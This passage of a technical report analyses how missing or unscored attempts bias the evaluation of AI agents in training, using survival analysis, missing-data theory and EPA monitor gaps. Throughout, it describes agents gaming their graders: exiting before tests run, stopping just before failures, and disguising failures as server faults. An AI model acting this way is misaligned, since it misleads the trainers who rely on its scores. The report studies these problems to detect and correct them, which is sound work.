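Ordinary fill-in was slightly more accurate when everyone was honest, but on two of the datasets it did no better than guessing when applicants could hide information. Applicants benefit from hiding a value when the filled-in one looks better. In some tests with only four pieces of information, the filled-in values happened to count against applicants, and ordinary fill-in did about as well as the truthful methods. MINCUT did poorly when given all the information, with 50% to 55% accuracy, because there were too many combinations to learn from.

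A coding grader can use the same idea as IC-LR by adding a point for each test the agent passes. If the grader instead starts from full marks and subtracts a point for each failure, an agent that exits before the tests run gets full marks. The experiments give less guidance on learning a rule from an agent's own records, because Krishnaswamy and colleagues assume that nobody hid anything in the training data.

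### A rule that gets harsher as gaps become common

US power plants must measure their own emissions, so regulators have had to choose values to fill in when measurements are missing. *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (40 CFR Part 75) requires the plant's owner to substitute a value for every missing hour. For sulphur dioxide, the value depends on how often the monitor has been working and how long the outage lasts.

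| Share of hours with valid data | Short outage | Longer outage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (up to 24 hours) | 90th percentile of recent readings |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (up to 8 hours) | 95th percentile of recent readings |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | Highest concentration the plant could produce |

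Recent readings are those from the last 720 hours of valid data. In the longer outages covered by the first two rows, the owner must use the percentile or the average of the hours before and after the outage, whichever is higher. The regulation doesn't give a reason for the schedule, but occasional faults bring the owner little penalty, while an unreliable monitor makes the plant look as dirty as it could be.

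The schedule still allows some hiding. If a monitor that has otherwise worked well fails for one hour while emissions double, the owner reports the average of the normal hours on either side. The 95% threshold limits how often this can happen. In training, an agent that succeeds half the time and hides 50 failures in every 1,000 attempts would still meet such a threshold. If the trainer filled those gaps with the average of the agent's scored attempts, the agent's recorded success rate would be 52.6% instead of 50%. B has scores for only 60% of its attempts, so it would get the lowest possible value for every blank.

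The regulation also lets owners replace the harshest assumptions with evidence. If a plant has equipment that removes sulphur dioxide, the owner can use lower values by showing that the equipment was working during the outage. The owner needs no substitute value if a certified backup monitor took readings during the missing hour.

### The cost of harsh rules

A harsh rule punishes an agent for faults it didn't cause. Policy C succeeds 80% of the time, but a random server fault leaves it with the same records as B. Counting unscored attempts as failures puts both at 48%, below A's 60%, which is the correct ranking for B but not for C. Giving those attempts any value above 0.3 would put C ahead of A, but it would also put B ahead, so no single value can rank both correctly. Krishnaswamy and colleagues recognise the same problem in lending, where a truthful rule may turn away immigrants who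 have no credit history, and they consider it partly unavoidable.

Harsh rules can also discourage an agent from attempting hard tasks or using slow methods. Suppose a fast method always finishes and succeeds half the time, while a slower one runs out of time on 20% of attempts and succeeds on 70% of the rest, or 56% of all attempts. If blanks count as zero, the slower method has the higher average reward, 0.56 against 0.50. With a penalty of −1, its average falls to 0.56 − 0.20 = 0.36, and training favours the fast method, which solves fewer tasks. Any penalty larger than 0.3 has this effect. Counting blanks as zero can also discourage slow methods, if the agent will have more time in use than in training.

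A trainer can reduce these problems by recording why each score went missing and using a harsh value only when the agent could have caused the loss. Software the agent can't influence has to make this record, or the agent may learn to make its failures look like server faults. Running the grader again also helps. If C's server fault occurs independently on each run, three more runs would leave only 2.6% of its attempts unscored, so the value the trainer chose for them would hardly matter. Rerunning helps less when an answer's content crashes the grader, because the same answer would probably crash it all four times.

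## Attempts the agent can end early

An attempt without a final score can still leave useful records. If an agent passes two stages of a task and then stops, the trainer knows how those stages went but not how the third would have gone. Statisticians who study how long patients live or machines last call such a record censored, meaning that it covers the case only up to a certain moment. Their methods make good use of unfinished attempts, provided that the moment a record ends gives no information about what would have come next. That condition fails when an agent stops because it expects to fail.

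### Estimating success from unfinished attempts

Suppose a task has three stages and an agent has a 10% chance of failing at each. Of 2,000 attempts, 1,800 would pass the first stage, 1,620 the second and 1,458 the third, a success rate of 72.9%. Then suppose a server fault cuts off a third of the surviving attempts after the first stage and a third of those remaining after the second, regardless of how they are going.

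| Stage | Attempts that start it | Failures | Cut off afterwards | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 200 | 600 | 90% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 120 | 360 | 90% |
| 3 | 720 | 72 | 0 | 90% |

Only 648 attempts finish successfully. Counting the cut-off attempts as failures gives a success rate of 32%. Dropping them gives 648 out of 1,040, or 62%. The 62% figure is too low even though the fault occurs at random, because an attempt that fails early leaves less time for the fault to occur.

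Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, describe a method that estimates one stage at a time. If n_j attempts start stage j and d_j of them fail there, the estimated chance of passing every stage is the product

Π (1 − d_j / n_j)

Here, multiplying the stages' pass rates gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, which is correct. An attempt that the fault cuts off after the first stage counts towards that stage's pass rate but not towards those of later stages. In one of Kaplan and Meier's examples, the method estimates that 12.7% of items last two years. Leaving out the 250 survivors followed for only one year would give 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd.

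The method assumes that attempts still under observation fail at the same rate as the others would have if the trainer had kept following them. This is the independent-censoring assumption. In its simplest form, the time T at which an attempt would fail is statistically independent of the time C at which observation would end. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher (2025), in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data*, explain that a weaker condition is enough:

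P(fails at stage j | passed the earlier stages, still observed) = P(fails at stage j | passed the earlier stages)

Some medical trials, for example, end after a planned number of events, such as deaths. How long one patient is observed then depends on what happens to the others, but knowing about the others doesn't change that patient's own risk. A trainer could likewise end a whole batch at its hundredth failure and still use the method, as long as the attempts don't affect one another.

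### An agent that stops just before it fails

Suppose instead that there is no server fault, but the agent foresees half of its failures and stops just before them.

| Stage | Attempts that start it | Would fail | Stop first | Recorded failures | Recorded pass rate | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 1,800 | 180 | 90 | 90 | 95% | 90% |
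| 3 | 1,620 | 162 | 81 | 81 | 95% | 90% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, although only 72.9% of attempts would succeed if the agent never stopped early. The method treats the stopped attempts as if they were as likely to succeed as the attempts that continued. In effect, it counts about 257 of the 271 stopped attempts as successes, although all of them were about to fail.

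Part of that credit comes from a convention about ties. When a failure and a loss have the same recorded time, Kaplan and Meier count the failure first, so an attempt that stops during a stage counts as having passed it. But this agent's stops come before the failures. Removing them first leaves 1,900 attempts in the first stage, of which 1,800 (94.7%) pass. The pass rate is the same in the other two stages, so the estimate falls only to 85.0%.

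Dropping the stopped attempts overstates the success rate, giving 1,458 successes out of 1,729, or 84.3%. Counting them as failures gives the correct rate, 72.9%, because this agent stops only when it is about to fail. The same rule gave 32% when the server fault ended the attempts.

The recorded failure rate of 5% per stage accurately describes what this agent does when it is free to stop. Beyersmann and colleagues make the same point about patients who can die of heart disease or of something else. Researchers can treat the other deaths as censoring and correctly estimate the rate of heart deaths among people still alive. The error comes from multiplying the rates together and interpreting the result as what would happen if the other event never occurred.

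Training an agent to maximize the Kaplan-Meier estimate would reward it for foreseeing its failures better, even if its work didn't improve. The estimate would rise to 92.7% if the agent learned to foresee three quarters of its failures, and to 100% if it foresaw all of them, but in both cases the agent would still finish 72.9% of its attempts.

### Why more attempts don't settle it

Kaplan and Meier already knew that they couldn't detect this kind of dependence from their records. They write that if an analyst knows only when each case ended and whether it ended in a death or a loss, a model in which deaths and losses are independent can always reproduce the data, and so can many models in which they are dependent.

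Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proves a general version for an animal exposed to several possible causes of death. Each cause has a time at which it would kill the animal if it were the only risk, but a researcher sees only the earliest time and its cause. Some set of independent times can reproduce any pattern of such records exactly, so the records don't identify the joint distribution of the times. For an agent, the two times are when it would fail and when it would stop.

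A second agent fails 5% of the time at each stage and, after passing a stage, stops at random about 5.3% of the time. In 2,000 attempts it records 100 failures and 100 stops in the first stage, 90 of each in the second, and 81 of each in the third, the same counts as the agent with foresight. If it never stopped, it would succeed 85.7% of the time. These records fit any success rate from 72.9%, if every stopped attempt would have failed, to about 86.5%, if every one would have succeeded.

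More attempts don't help, because Tsiatis already assumes that the researcher knows the probabilities of the observable events exactly, and a larger sample only brings a trainer closer to knowing them. The theorem also means that a good fit is no evidence for independence, since an independent model can always fit perfectly.

The error can go in either direction. In Tsiatis's example of two diseases, animals that would die late from one tend to die early from the other. With one choice of numbers, an animal exposed only to the first disease has a 37% chance of living to age 10, but the calculation that assumes independence gives 14%. In *Semi-Parametric Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times* (2022), Smith, Gao and colleagues describe an asthma trial whose participants may have put off appointments because they felt well or because they felt too ill.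 The data can't show which reason mattered more.

Additional assumptions can restore identification. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which recorded characteristics of each case are enough, if the failure times follow one of two standard types of model. *Modelling of Dependent Competing Risks by First Passage Times of Wiener Processes* (Lindqvist and Skogsrud, 2006) uses a different assumption from maintenance engineering, where crews try to service a machine just before it breaks. This assumption, called random signs, is that whether the crew services a machine in time is independent of when the machine would have failed. The recorded failures are then a representative sample of all failure times, so an analyst can leave out the machines serviced first.

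For the agent with foresight, leaving out the stopped attempts gives an incorrect 84.3%. The random-signs assumption fails because the agent stops half of the attempts that would fail and none of those that would succeed. The recorded failures accurately show how failures divide among the three stages, but not how many attempts would have failed.

### Dropout in sequential decisions

Wang and colleagues study the same problem when a policy makes a decision at every step and earns a reward each time. They assume monotone missingness, which means that once a record breaks off, everything later is missing too. Let O_t be 1 if the record is still running at step t. The dropout propensity is the probability that it breaks off next:

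λ = P(O_{t+1} = 0 | S_t, A_t, R_{t+1}, S_{t+1}, O_t = 1)

Here S_t and A_t are the current state and action, and R_{t+1} and S_{t+1} are the reward and state that follow. The propensity can depend on the next reward and state even when the record ends before they appear.

A policy's value is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting slightly less. Standard methods estimate it using the fact that the value of taking an action in a state equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An analyst can check this relation on recorded steps alone. If dropout depends only on the current state, the action and the earlier history, the recorded steps are a fair sample of what follows each state and action. This is why Wang and colleagues could prove that the estimate still converges when data are missing at random. If dropout also depends on the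 next reward or state, the recorded steps are a selected sample and the estimate can be biased.

Their correction, inverse probability weighting, gives each recorded step a weight of 1/(1 − λ). In the three-stage example, λ is 0.5 when the next result would be a failure and 0 when it would be a pass, so each recorded failure counts twice. The first stage then has 200 failures and 1,800 passes. The corrected pass rate is 90% at each of the three stages, and the product of these rates is the true 72.9%.

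This calculation works because the example gives λ. A trainer would have to estimate λ without seeing the rewards of the attempts that stopped. Wang and colleagues do this with a shadow variable, which is a recorded quantity that is related to the reward and affects dropout only through what happens next.

In the simulations, higher rewards made dropout more likely, so the recorded steps looked worse than they should. The table shows results for records of up to ten steps, with 250 simulated datasets for each sample size. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of datasets.

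| Estimate when dropout depends on the reward | Average error, 500 records | Intervals containing the true value | Average error, 1,000 records | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | −0.60 | 90% | −0.61 | 82% |
| Weighted, with the right form of dropout model | −0.02 | 98% | −0.02 | 94% |

Doubling the data narrowed the unweighted estimate's intervals without reducing its error, so they missed the true value more often. When dropout depended only on earlier rewards and states, the unweighted estimate's average error was about −0.03 at both sample sizes.

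Wang and colleagues also apply the correction to hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The patients who died were sicker and left shorter records, and the researchers warn that ignoring this pattern could understate how much treatments affect organ failure scores. About 72% of patients lacked a full 48-hour record because they had left intensive care early or died. But the researchers modelled only early discharge, which tends to remove patients who are doing well, because they judged deaths within that period to be rare.

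The correction raised the estimated value of the doctors' existing policy from 2.36 to 2.38, and of the best learned policy from 5.00 to 5.12. These changes are much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.3 and 0.6, and nobody knows the true values. The researchers therefore took 4,490 complete records and deleted the ends of some by a rule they had written. The complete records gave an estimate of 1.08 for the doctors' policy. The shortened records gave 0.50 without weights and 0.99 with them. Weighting also brought the estimates for the three learned policies closer to those from the complete records, though all four comparisons used the same shortened dataset.

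### When the agent decides when to stop

When an agent chooses when to stop, the correction is most likely to fail in estimating λ. Wang and colleagues use a patient's previous consciousness score as the shadow variable, because the decision to discharge someone should depend on their current condition and not on the earlier score. But an agent can base its decision to stop on anything it has read. If a compiler warning early in the transcript predicts failure, the agent may also take it as a reason to stop. Among attempts that would have ended the same way, the agent then stops those with the warning more often, so the warning is not a valid shadow variable.

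The definition of λ also extends only one step ahead. An agent in the first stage might foresee a failure in the third and stop immediately, and then the next reward and state wouldn't explain the stop. Wang and colleagues suggest adding earlier information to the state when dropout depends on several past steps. That would help here only if the records contained the agent's forecast or everything the forecast was based on.

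If the agent foresees every failure, positivity fails too, because λ is 1 whenever the next result would be a failure. The records then contain no failures to weight.

Correcting for early endings can also change which policy the value describes. In the hospital data, the policy chooses treatments and staff decide on discharge, so it makes sense to ask how the policy would do if nobody left early. When the agent itself decides to stop, stopping is part of its policy. A value that assumes the agent never stops early therefore describes a different policy, which the trainer may not be able to deploy.

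### Three endings that look alike

Training code often records only that an attempt has ended. The reason for the ending determines what the trainer can assume about the rest.

| Ending | What would have followed | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The task is over | Nothing | Use the recorded result and add no future reward |
| An outside limit cut the attempt off | More work, with prospects like those of similar attempts if the limit is unrelated to how the attempt was going | Estimate the rest from attempts that continued |
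| The agent stopped | More work, perhaps with worse prospects than those of similar attempts | Give the stop a value of its own, or find out what would have happened |

If the code treats an outside limit as the end of the task, it adds no future reward and undervalues whatever the agent was doing when time ran out. If it treats the agent's own stop as an outside limit, it adds the average future reward of attempts that carried on. In the three-stage example, an attempt that stopped just before failing in the first stage would get credit for about 0.9 of a success.

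An outside limit can be related to the agent's prospects, since experiments with length limits show that training can change how often an agent reaches one. And if every attempt has the same limit, no attempt shows what happens beyond it. If the longest observation was cut off before death, Kaplan and Meier leave their survival estimate undefined past that time, and say only that survival lies between zero and the last estimate.

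Lindqvist and Skogsrud analyse aircraft-radio data that distinguish all three endings. The airline removed 218 radios that had failed, 107 that its staff wrongly thought had failed, and 44 that had reached a fixed limit of 630 hours. They treat the fixed limit as independent censoring, but model the mistaken removals as responses to a warning sign that appears when a radio has worn down but still works. They could not have modelled the two differently if the data had recorded only that a radio was removed.

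Stopping early can also be the right decision. A crew that services a machine before it breaks has done its job, and so has an agent that stops before it deletes the wrong files. A trainer can encourage such stops by rewarding them. The reward should reflect the stop's value to the user, and an estimate of how the attempt would have continued doesn't measure that value.

### Outcomes that never exist

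Sometimes the later outcome doesn't exist, which researchers call truncation by death. *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs* (2023) gives the example of the IQ of a child who died before anyone could measure it. Analysts can try to recover ordinary missing data because a value exists, but this child has no later IQ, so a filled-in number would not describe the child.

*Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death* (Kurland, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) shows what goes wrong with four imaginary people who take a yearly memory and reasoning test scored from 0 to 100. Two of them live to 75 and score 90 and 74. The other two decline and die before 73. Extending their trends to age 75 gives scores of 64 and −10, the second of which is impossible on the test. All four then average 54.5, which describes an "immortal cohort" in which nobody dies. The two survivors average 82. Standard statistical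 models treat every gap as missing at random, so they can extend the trends this way without the analyst noticing.

Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, report that 15% of sepsis patients in the database that Wang and colleagues used die and so have no outcome at 48 hours. They object that researchers often apply weights designed for censoring to these deaths. Their method records dropout and death separately. It uses weights for dropout, but to handle death it instead estimates how well a policy would do among patients who would survive under any of the treatments.

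A coding agent can face the same problem if the trainer scores how fast its programs run, because a program that doesn't build has no speed. Suppose an ordinary policy builds working programs for 600 of 1,000 tasks, and 450 of them are fast. A careful policy builds working programs for the same 600 tasks and another 200, and 560 of its 800 programs are fast. The ordinary policy looks better among programs that build, because 75% of its programs are fast, compared with 70% for the careful policy. But the careful policy's percentage includes 200 tasks that the ordinary policy couldn't complete, which may be harder.

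The fair comparison of speed uses the 600 tasks that both policies complete. If the trainer has results from each policy on separate random samples of tasks, the records don't show which of the careful policy's programs are for those shared tasks. The careful policy has 560 fast programs, and at most 200 of them can come from the extra tasks, so between 360 and 560 come from the shared ones. Its rate on the shared tasks is therefore between 60% and 93%, a range that includes the ordinary policy's 75%.

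*Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (Huang and Jiang, 2026) derives bounds of this kind for medical treatments, assuming that treatment never causes a death. Park and colleagues get a single number by also assuming that patients who would survive under any treatment do as well, on average, as other survivors with similar records. For the coding agent, that would mean assuming that the extra 200 tasks are no harder than the rest, after accounting for what the records show.

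Huang and Jiang also warn that a policy can do well among patients who would always survive while causing deaths among others. They therefore consider only policies that keep at least as many patients alive as an existing policy does, and from these they pick the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the existing policy. A trainer could similarly require a new policy to build at least as many programs as the old one before comparing the programs' speeds.

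For many purposes, the trainer can use an outcome that exists for every attempt. Kurland and colleagues suggest counting the people who are both alive and healthy at a given age. In their example, that is one person out of four if a score of at least 80 counts as healthy. For the coding agent, the trainer can count the tasks that end with a fast, working program. The careful policy does better on this measure, with 560 tasks against 450.

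## What the records cannot show, and outside evidence that can

Tsiatis proved that it is impossible to tell from records of when attempts ended whether stopping is related to failing. A similar result holds for missing data in general, so no test of the log alone can determine whether rewards are missing at random. To answer that question, a trainer needs assumptions about what causes the blanks, or evidence from outside the log.

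### Two explanations that fit equally well

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, argue that an analyst can match any MNAR model with a MAR model that fits the recorded data exactly as well. For rewards, the argument starts by splitting the probability of an unscored attempt into two factors, where X stands for everything else in its records:

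P(X, R, O = 0) = P(X, O = 0) × P(R | X, O = 0)

The log shows how many attempts with records X went unscored, which determines the first factor. It contains no information about the rewards of those attempts, so the second factor comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions. The analyst can replace the second factor with P(R | X, O = 1), the distribution of rewards among scored attempts with the same records. The new model predicts the same recorded counts as the original, and its rewards are missing at random by construction.

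For policy B, with nothing else on record, the second factor is one number: the success rate of the unscored attempts.

| Assumed success rate of unscored attempts | Chance that a success gets a score | Chance that a failure gets a score | Predicted records | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 480 successes, 120 failures, 400 blanks | 50% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 480 successes, 120 failures, 400 blanks | 80% |

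Both models predict the log perfectly, so the analyst can't use any measure of fit to choose between them. Logging more about each attempt doesn't change this, because the analyst can make the same replacement within every group of attempts with the same records.

The general recipe in the 2008 paper needs a correction because it fills in the blanks from the original model's overall success rate, not from the scored attempts. For B that rate is 50%, so the new model would have an overall success rate of 68%, and successes would still be more likely than failures to get a score (0.71 against 0.38). This model fits the counts, but its rewards aren't missing at random. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) explains that the recipe produces a MAR model only if the original model meets a certain condition. When every attempt is either fully recorded or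 missing the same one value, the original model meets that condition exactly when it is already MAR. The table instead uses the formulas that Molenberghs and colleagues give for dropout, which do fill in blanks from the scored cases. Morikawa and colleagues also credit work from 1997 with showing that a MAR explanation exists for any pattern of records, as long as the variables take finitely many values.

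There is also at most one such explanation if every kind of attempt has some chance of a complete record. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, point out that all methods that assume only MAR therefore converge on the same answer as the data grow. For B that answer is 80%, whether the trainer uses weighting, imputation or maximum likelihood, so agreement between these methods is not evidence that the answer is right.

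Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a survey taken about a month before Slovenia's vote on independence. Many people answered "don't know" when asked whether they supported independence or would vote. Nine models of these missing answers gave estimates from 74% to 89% for the share who would turn out and vote yes. Four of the models fitted the recorded answers perfectly but gave different predictions for the missing ones, while the missing-at-random (MAR) versions of those four all gave 89.2%. In the vote, the share was 88.5%.

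The researchers take this as support for using MAR in the main analysis. But it was the vote that showed which estimate was close, and the result depends on why people said "don't know". For B, the same preference for MAR would produce a 30-point error.

### Drawing the causes of missing data

A trainer can't identify the mechanism from the log, so they have to reason about what causes the blanks. Mohan and Pearl do this with missingness graphs. In this report's notation, a trainer would draw one as follows.

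1. Draw a node for each variable, such as task length and the reward R, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.
2. For each variable that can go missing, add a node O, with an arrow from everything that affects whether the value gets recorded.
3. If two nodes share a cause that nobody recorded, join them with a two-headed arrow.
4. Add a node for the logged value, which equals R when O = 1 and is blank when O = 0.

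The trainer then looks for open paths between R and O. Grouping attempts by a common cause closes the open path through it, but grouping them by a node where two arrows meet head to head opens a path that was closed.

| What causes the blanks | Arrows | Class | Is the success rate recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random server fault | None into O | MCAR | Yes |
| A time limit that affects long tasks more, with length logged | Length → R, length → O | MAR | Yes |
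| Unlogged confusion that makes the agent both fail and ramble | R ↔ O | MNAR | No |
| A grader that crashes on wrong answers | R → O | MNAR | No |

The rule about arrows that meet head to head means that adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds on 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The server is busy half the time, regardless of the task. It loses 80% of scores when busy and none when quiet. These losses are unrelated to difficulty, so the plain average of the remaining scores is the correct 50%.

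Suppose the log marks an attempt as slow if the task was hard or the server was busy. If the trainer groups attempts by this mark and weights each group by its size, the estimate drops to 41%. Every easy task in the slow group ran on a busy server, so most of the easy attempts in that group lost their scores, and the group's remaining scores come mainly from hard tasks. Mathur and colleagues recommend adjusting only for fully recorded variables that causally affect the quantity of interest or its chance of going missing. In their analysis of a Stockholm health survey, this meant leaving out income; adjusting for it had pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

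### When MNAR data are enough

Some MNAR graphs still allow recovery. Suppose each attempt has two parts, graded at the end. Failing one part often corrupts files that the grader needs for the other, so each part keeps its score 90% of the time if the other succeeded and 50% if the other failed. The data are MNAR because the result that caused a blank may itself be blank.

Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 400 pass both parts, 400 fail both, and 200 pass exactly one. On average, 514 attempts keep both scores, and 324 of those (63%) pass both parts, far above the true rate of 40%.

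Mohan and Pearl's method corrects this. Among attempts with a recorded part 1 score, the trainer can see that 90% of successes and 50% of failures also have a part 2 score. Attempts with a recorded part 2 score give the recording probabilities for part 1 in the same way. The trainer then divides the 324 attempts by 0.9 × 0.9 and gets 400, the correct number.

This method works because each part's result is sometimes visible when the other part's score is missing. If a reward causes its own missingness, the trainer would have to compare how often successes and failures get scores. The records don't allow this comparison, because R is visible only when O = 1 and the trainer can't tell which unscored attempts succeeded. Mohan and Pearl give the example of an income survey in which very rich and very poor people are reluctant to answer. They show that no method can recover the distribution of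 income from those answers alone, however many people take part. Recovery may be possible if the records also include a shadow variable.

### Which assumptions a trainer can test

A trainer can often refute the claim that scores are missing completely at random. If a random server fault caused the missing scores, scored and unscored attempts would have similar lengths, so a clear difference in length rules that explanation out.

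Mohan and Pearl show that MAR is testable only if at least two variables have missing values. In the two-part example, the trainer can take the attempts with a part 1 score and compare part 1's success rate between those with and without a part 2 score. The rate is 72% with a part 2 score and 22% without one, so the test rejects MAR. If the two rates had been equal, MAR could still have been false.

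This is consistent with Molenberghs and colleagues because Mohan and Pearl use a stricter definition of MAR. Their definition lets missingness depend only on variables recorded for every attempt, while the usual one also lets it depend on any other values recorded for a particular attempt. When only the reward can go missing, the two definitions are equivalent and the trainer can't test either.

Nabi and Bhattacharya (2022), in *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models*, extend these tests to records with several incomplete variables. Suppose a task has two stages, and a trainer wants to test whether the first stage's score goes missing for reasons unrelated to the second stage's result. Using only attempts with a second-stage score can create a false association if the first stage affects whether that score gets recorded. Nabi and Bhattacharya correct for this by applying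 inverse probability weighting to these attempts, which mimics a log where the second-stage score never goes missing. They then compare two models for predicting first-stage blanks, one that uses the second-stage result and one that doesn't. The test rejects the assumption if using the result improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

With more stages, the procedure works backwards from the last one. Each step uses fewer attempts, so the tests become less likely to detect a problem. The procedure also needs some attempts that are missing an early score but have a later one, and an agent that ends attempts early leaves none of these. The assumption in doubt for B is that no variable affects its own missingness, which Nabi and Bhattacharya say is often untestable.

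Morikawa and colleagues propose a different test, which fills in missing values from a fitted model and checks whether the completed data match that model. A mismatch could mean that the model has the wrong shape or that the missingness assumption is false. A single reward that is either success or failure has no shape to check.

### Scoring a random sample of the blanks

The most direct way to choose between the explanations for B is to find out how some unscored attempts would have scored. Mohan and Pearl mention this approach, called double sampling, in which researchers track down a random sample of people who didn't respond. They cite a study that estimated deaths among HIV patients in Zambia, including patients who had stopped going to their clinics.

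A trainer could do the same through follow-up scoring. Suppose the trainer picks 40 of B's 400 blanks at random, scores them and finds 2 successes. That suggests that about 5% of the blanks, or 20 of the 400, are successes. Adding the 480 scored successes gives about 500 out of 1,000, or 50%.

With a sample of 40, the exact 95% interval for the blanks' success rate runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If the true rate were 17%, a sample that size would contain two or fewer successes only about 2.5% of the time. This puts B's overall success rate on these 1,000 attempts between roughly 48% and 55%, below A's 60%. Comparing the two policies on new tasks also adds sampling error, with standard errors of about 1.6 points for A and 2.1 for B, but a gap of 10 points is still hard to explain by chance.

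An even smaller sample could rule out the MAR explanation. If 80% of the blanks were successes, five randomly chosen blanks would all be failures about once in 3,000 tries. For B, all five would be failures 77% of the time. The same check distinguishes B from policy C, which has identical records but loses its scores to a random server fault. Of 40 blanks from C, about 32 would be successes.

The trainer has to choose the sample at random and then score all of it. If ten of the 40 attempts cannot be scored, and two of the other 30 succeed, the sample could contain anywhere from 2 to 12 successes. Even ignoring sampling error, B's estimate would then lie between 50% and 60%, and the trainer could no longer be confident that A is better. Scoring only the attempts that are easy to recover would hide this problem.

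Whether follow-up scoring is possible depends on what went wrong and what the trainer kept.

| Why the score is missing | How to recover it | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| The grader crashed | Repair it and run it on the saved answer | The answer or the files it needs are gone |
| A limit cut the attempt off | Restore the saved state and let the agent continue | Nobody saved the state, or the outside world has changed |
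| The agent stopped early | Restart from just before the stop, with stopping disabled | The agent has done something irreversible |
| A sensor was off | Inspect the scene or use another recording | The scene has changed and no other recording exists |

Letting an attempt finish may also change the quantity the trainer is measuring, because an agent that learns it has more time could work differently.

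The trainer could also use follow-up scores in the training update. If the trainer follows up one blank in ten, each follow-up score would get a weight of ten. These weights make the update noisier, and the trainer has to keep sampling as training changes the agent's behaviour.

### Comparing blanks with earlier forecasts

A trainer who cannot recover the missing outcomes may still have predictions of them. Economists have used predictions of this kind to investigate missing air-pollution readings in the United States, where the people responsible for monitoring had a reason to avoid bad results.

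The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets pollution limits, but state and local governments run the monitors. Areas that exceed the limits face expensive requirements. The EPA usually lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter and ignores the missing days, much as a trainer does when masking blanks. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution, so it can predict which days would make its results worse.

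Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, begin with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political retribution, causing days of traffic jams. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days around the closure, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The researchers ask whether the monitor tended to stop whenever officials expected high pollution, without trying to settle what caused this particular gap.

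They used public air-quality alerts as a record of those expectations. Jersey City had 21 alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. For each episode, the researchers compared the share of scheduled readings the monitor recorded within three days of the alert with the share it recorded 11 to 30 days before or after.

The monitor normally recorded 88% of its scheduled readings. In the week around an alert, the rate was 10.1 percentage points lower. The largest drop, on the alert day and the day before, was 28.6 points, or about 33% of the normal rate. To see whether chance could explain the weekly difference, the researchers assigned the 21 alerts to random dates 5,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. In 1.4% of these runs, the difference was at least as large, in either direction.

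They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 12% had p-values of 0.05 or less, when chance alone would produce about 5%, so as many as two-fifths of these flagged monitors could be false alarms. The excess came from monitors that recorded less around alerts. Chance doesn't explain why the flagged monitors cluster, however. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of them, and 23 of the 86 monitors tested in the Phoenix area were flagged. Monitors in counties that violated federal standards were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged.

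The researchers also estimated pollution on the missing days, using nearby monitors and a separate model that uses satellite data. At flagged monitors for fine particles, high pollution was more common on the missing days than on the recorded ones. The other monitors showed no such difference. This is some of the study's best evidence because it doesn't rely on the alerts.

Mu and colleagues considered several innocent explanations.

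- **Maintenance.** EPA officials suggested that agencies might take monitors offline to prepare them for a pollution episode. The researchers reply that this would have made the monitors miss the peaks. That shows the records were biased, but it doesn't rule out badly timed maintenance.
- **Weather.** Bad weather could both disrupt monitors and raise pollution. Three kinds of machine-learning model, given detailed weather data, predicted missing days no better than a rule that always predicted a reading.
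- **Effects of the gaps on the forecasts.** Forecasts use monitor readings, so gaps could affect alerts. But losing high readings should make alerts less likely, which is the opposite of the observed pattern.
- **Equipment limits.** Particle monitors can measure at least 200 micrograms per cubic metre, and over 99% of daily readings were below 100, so high pollution shouldn't have overwhelmed them.

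The clustering and the link to violations make deliberate shutdowns more plausible, but neither shows what any official intended. Mu and colleagues note that shutdowns around alerts bias the records whatever their cause, so a regulator can act on the pattern without proving intent.

A trainer could run a similar test, though this version is a proposal. A separate model would read the task and the early part of each attempt, and predict success or failure before anyone knows whether the attempt will get a score. Suppose its predictions are right 80% of the time for successes and failures alike, and that among attempts with the same outcome, they are unrelated to which ones go unscored. For B, 62% of the attempts predicted to fail would go unscored, compared with 18% of those predicted to succeed. For C, both figures would be 40%. Shuffling the predictions among the attempts would show how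 large a gap chance can produce. With 1,000 attempts, that gap is rarely more than about six percentage points.

A gap would rule out a purely random fault, but it wouldn't prove that the agent hides failures. Hard tasks may take longer and hit the time limit more often, so the trainer should also compare attempts of similar length and difficulty. The trainer could then compare training runs that mask blanks with runs that count them as failures. If the gap grows only under masking, the incentive to hide failures is a more likely cause.

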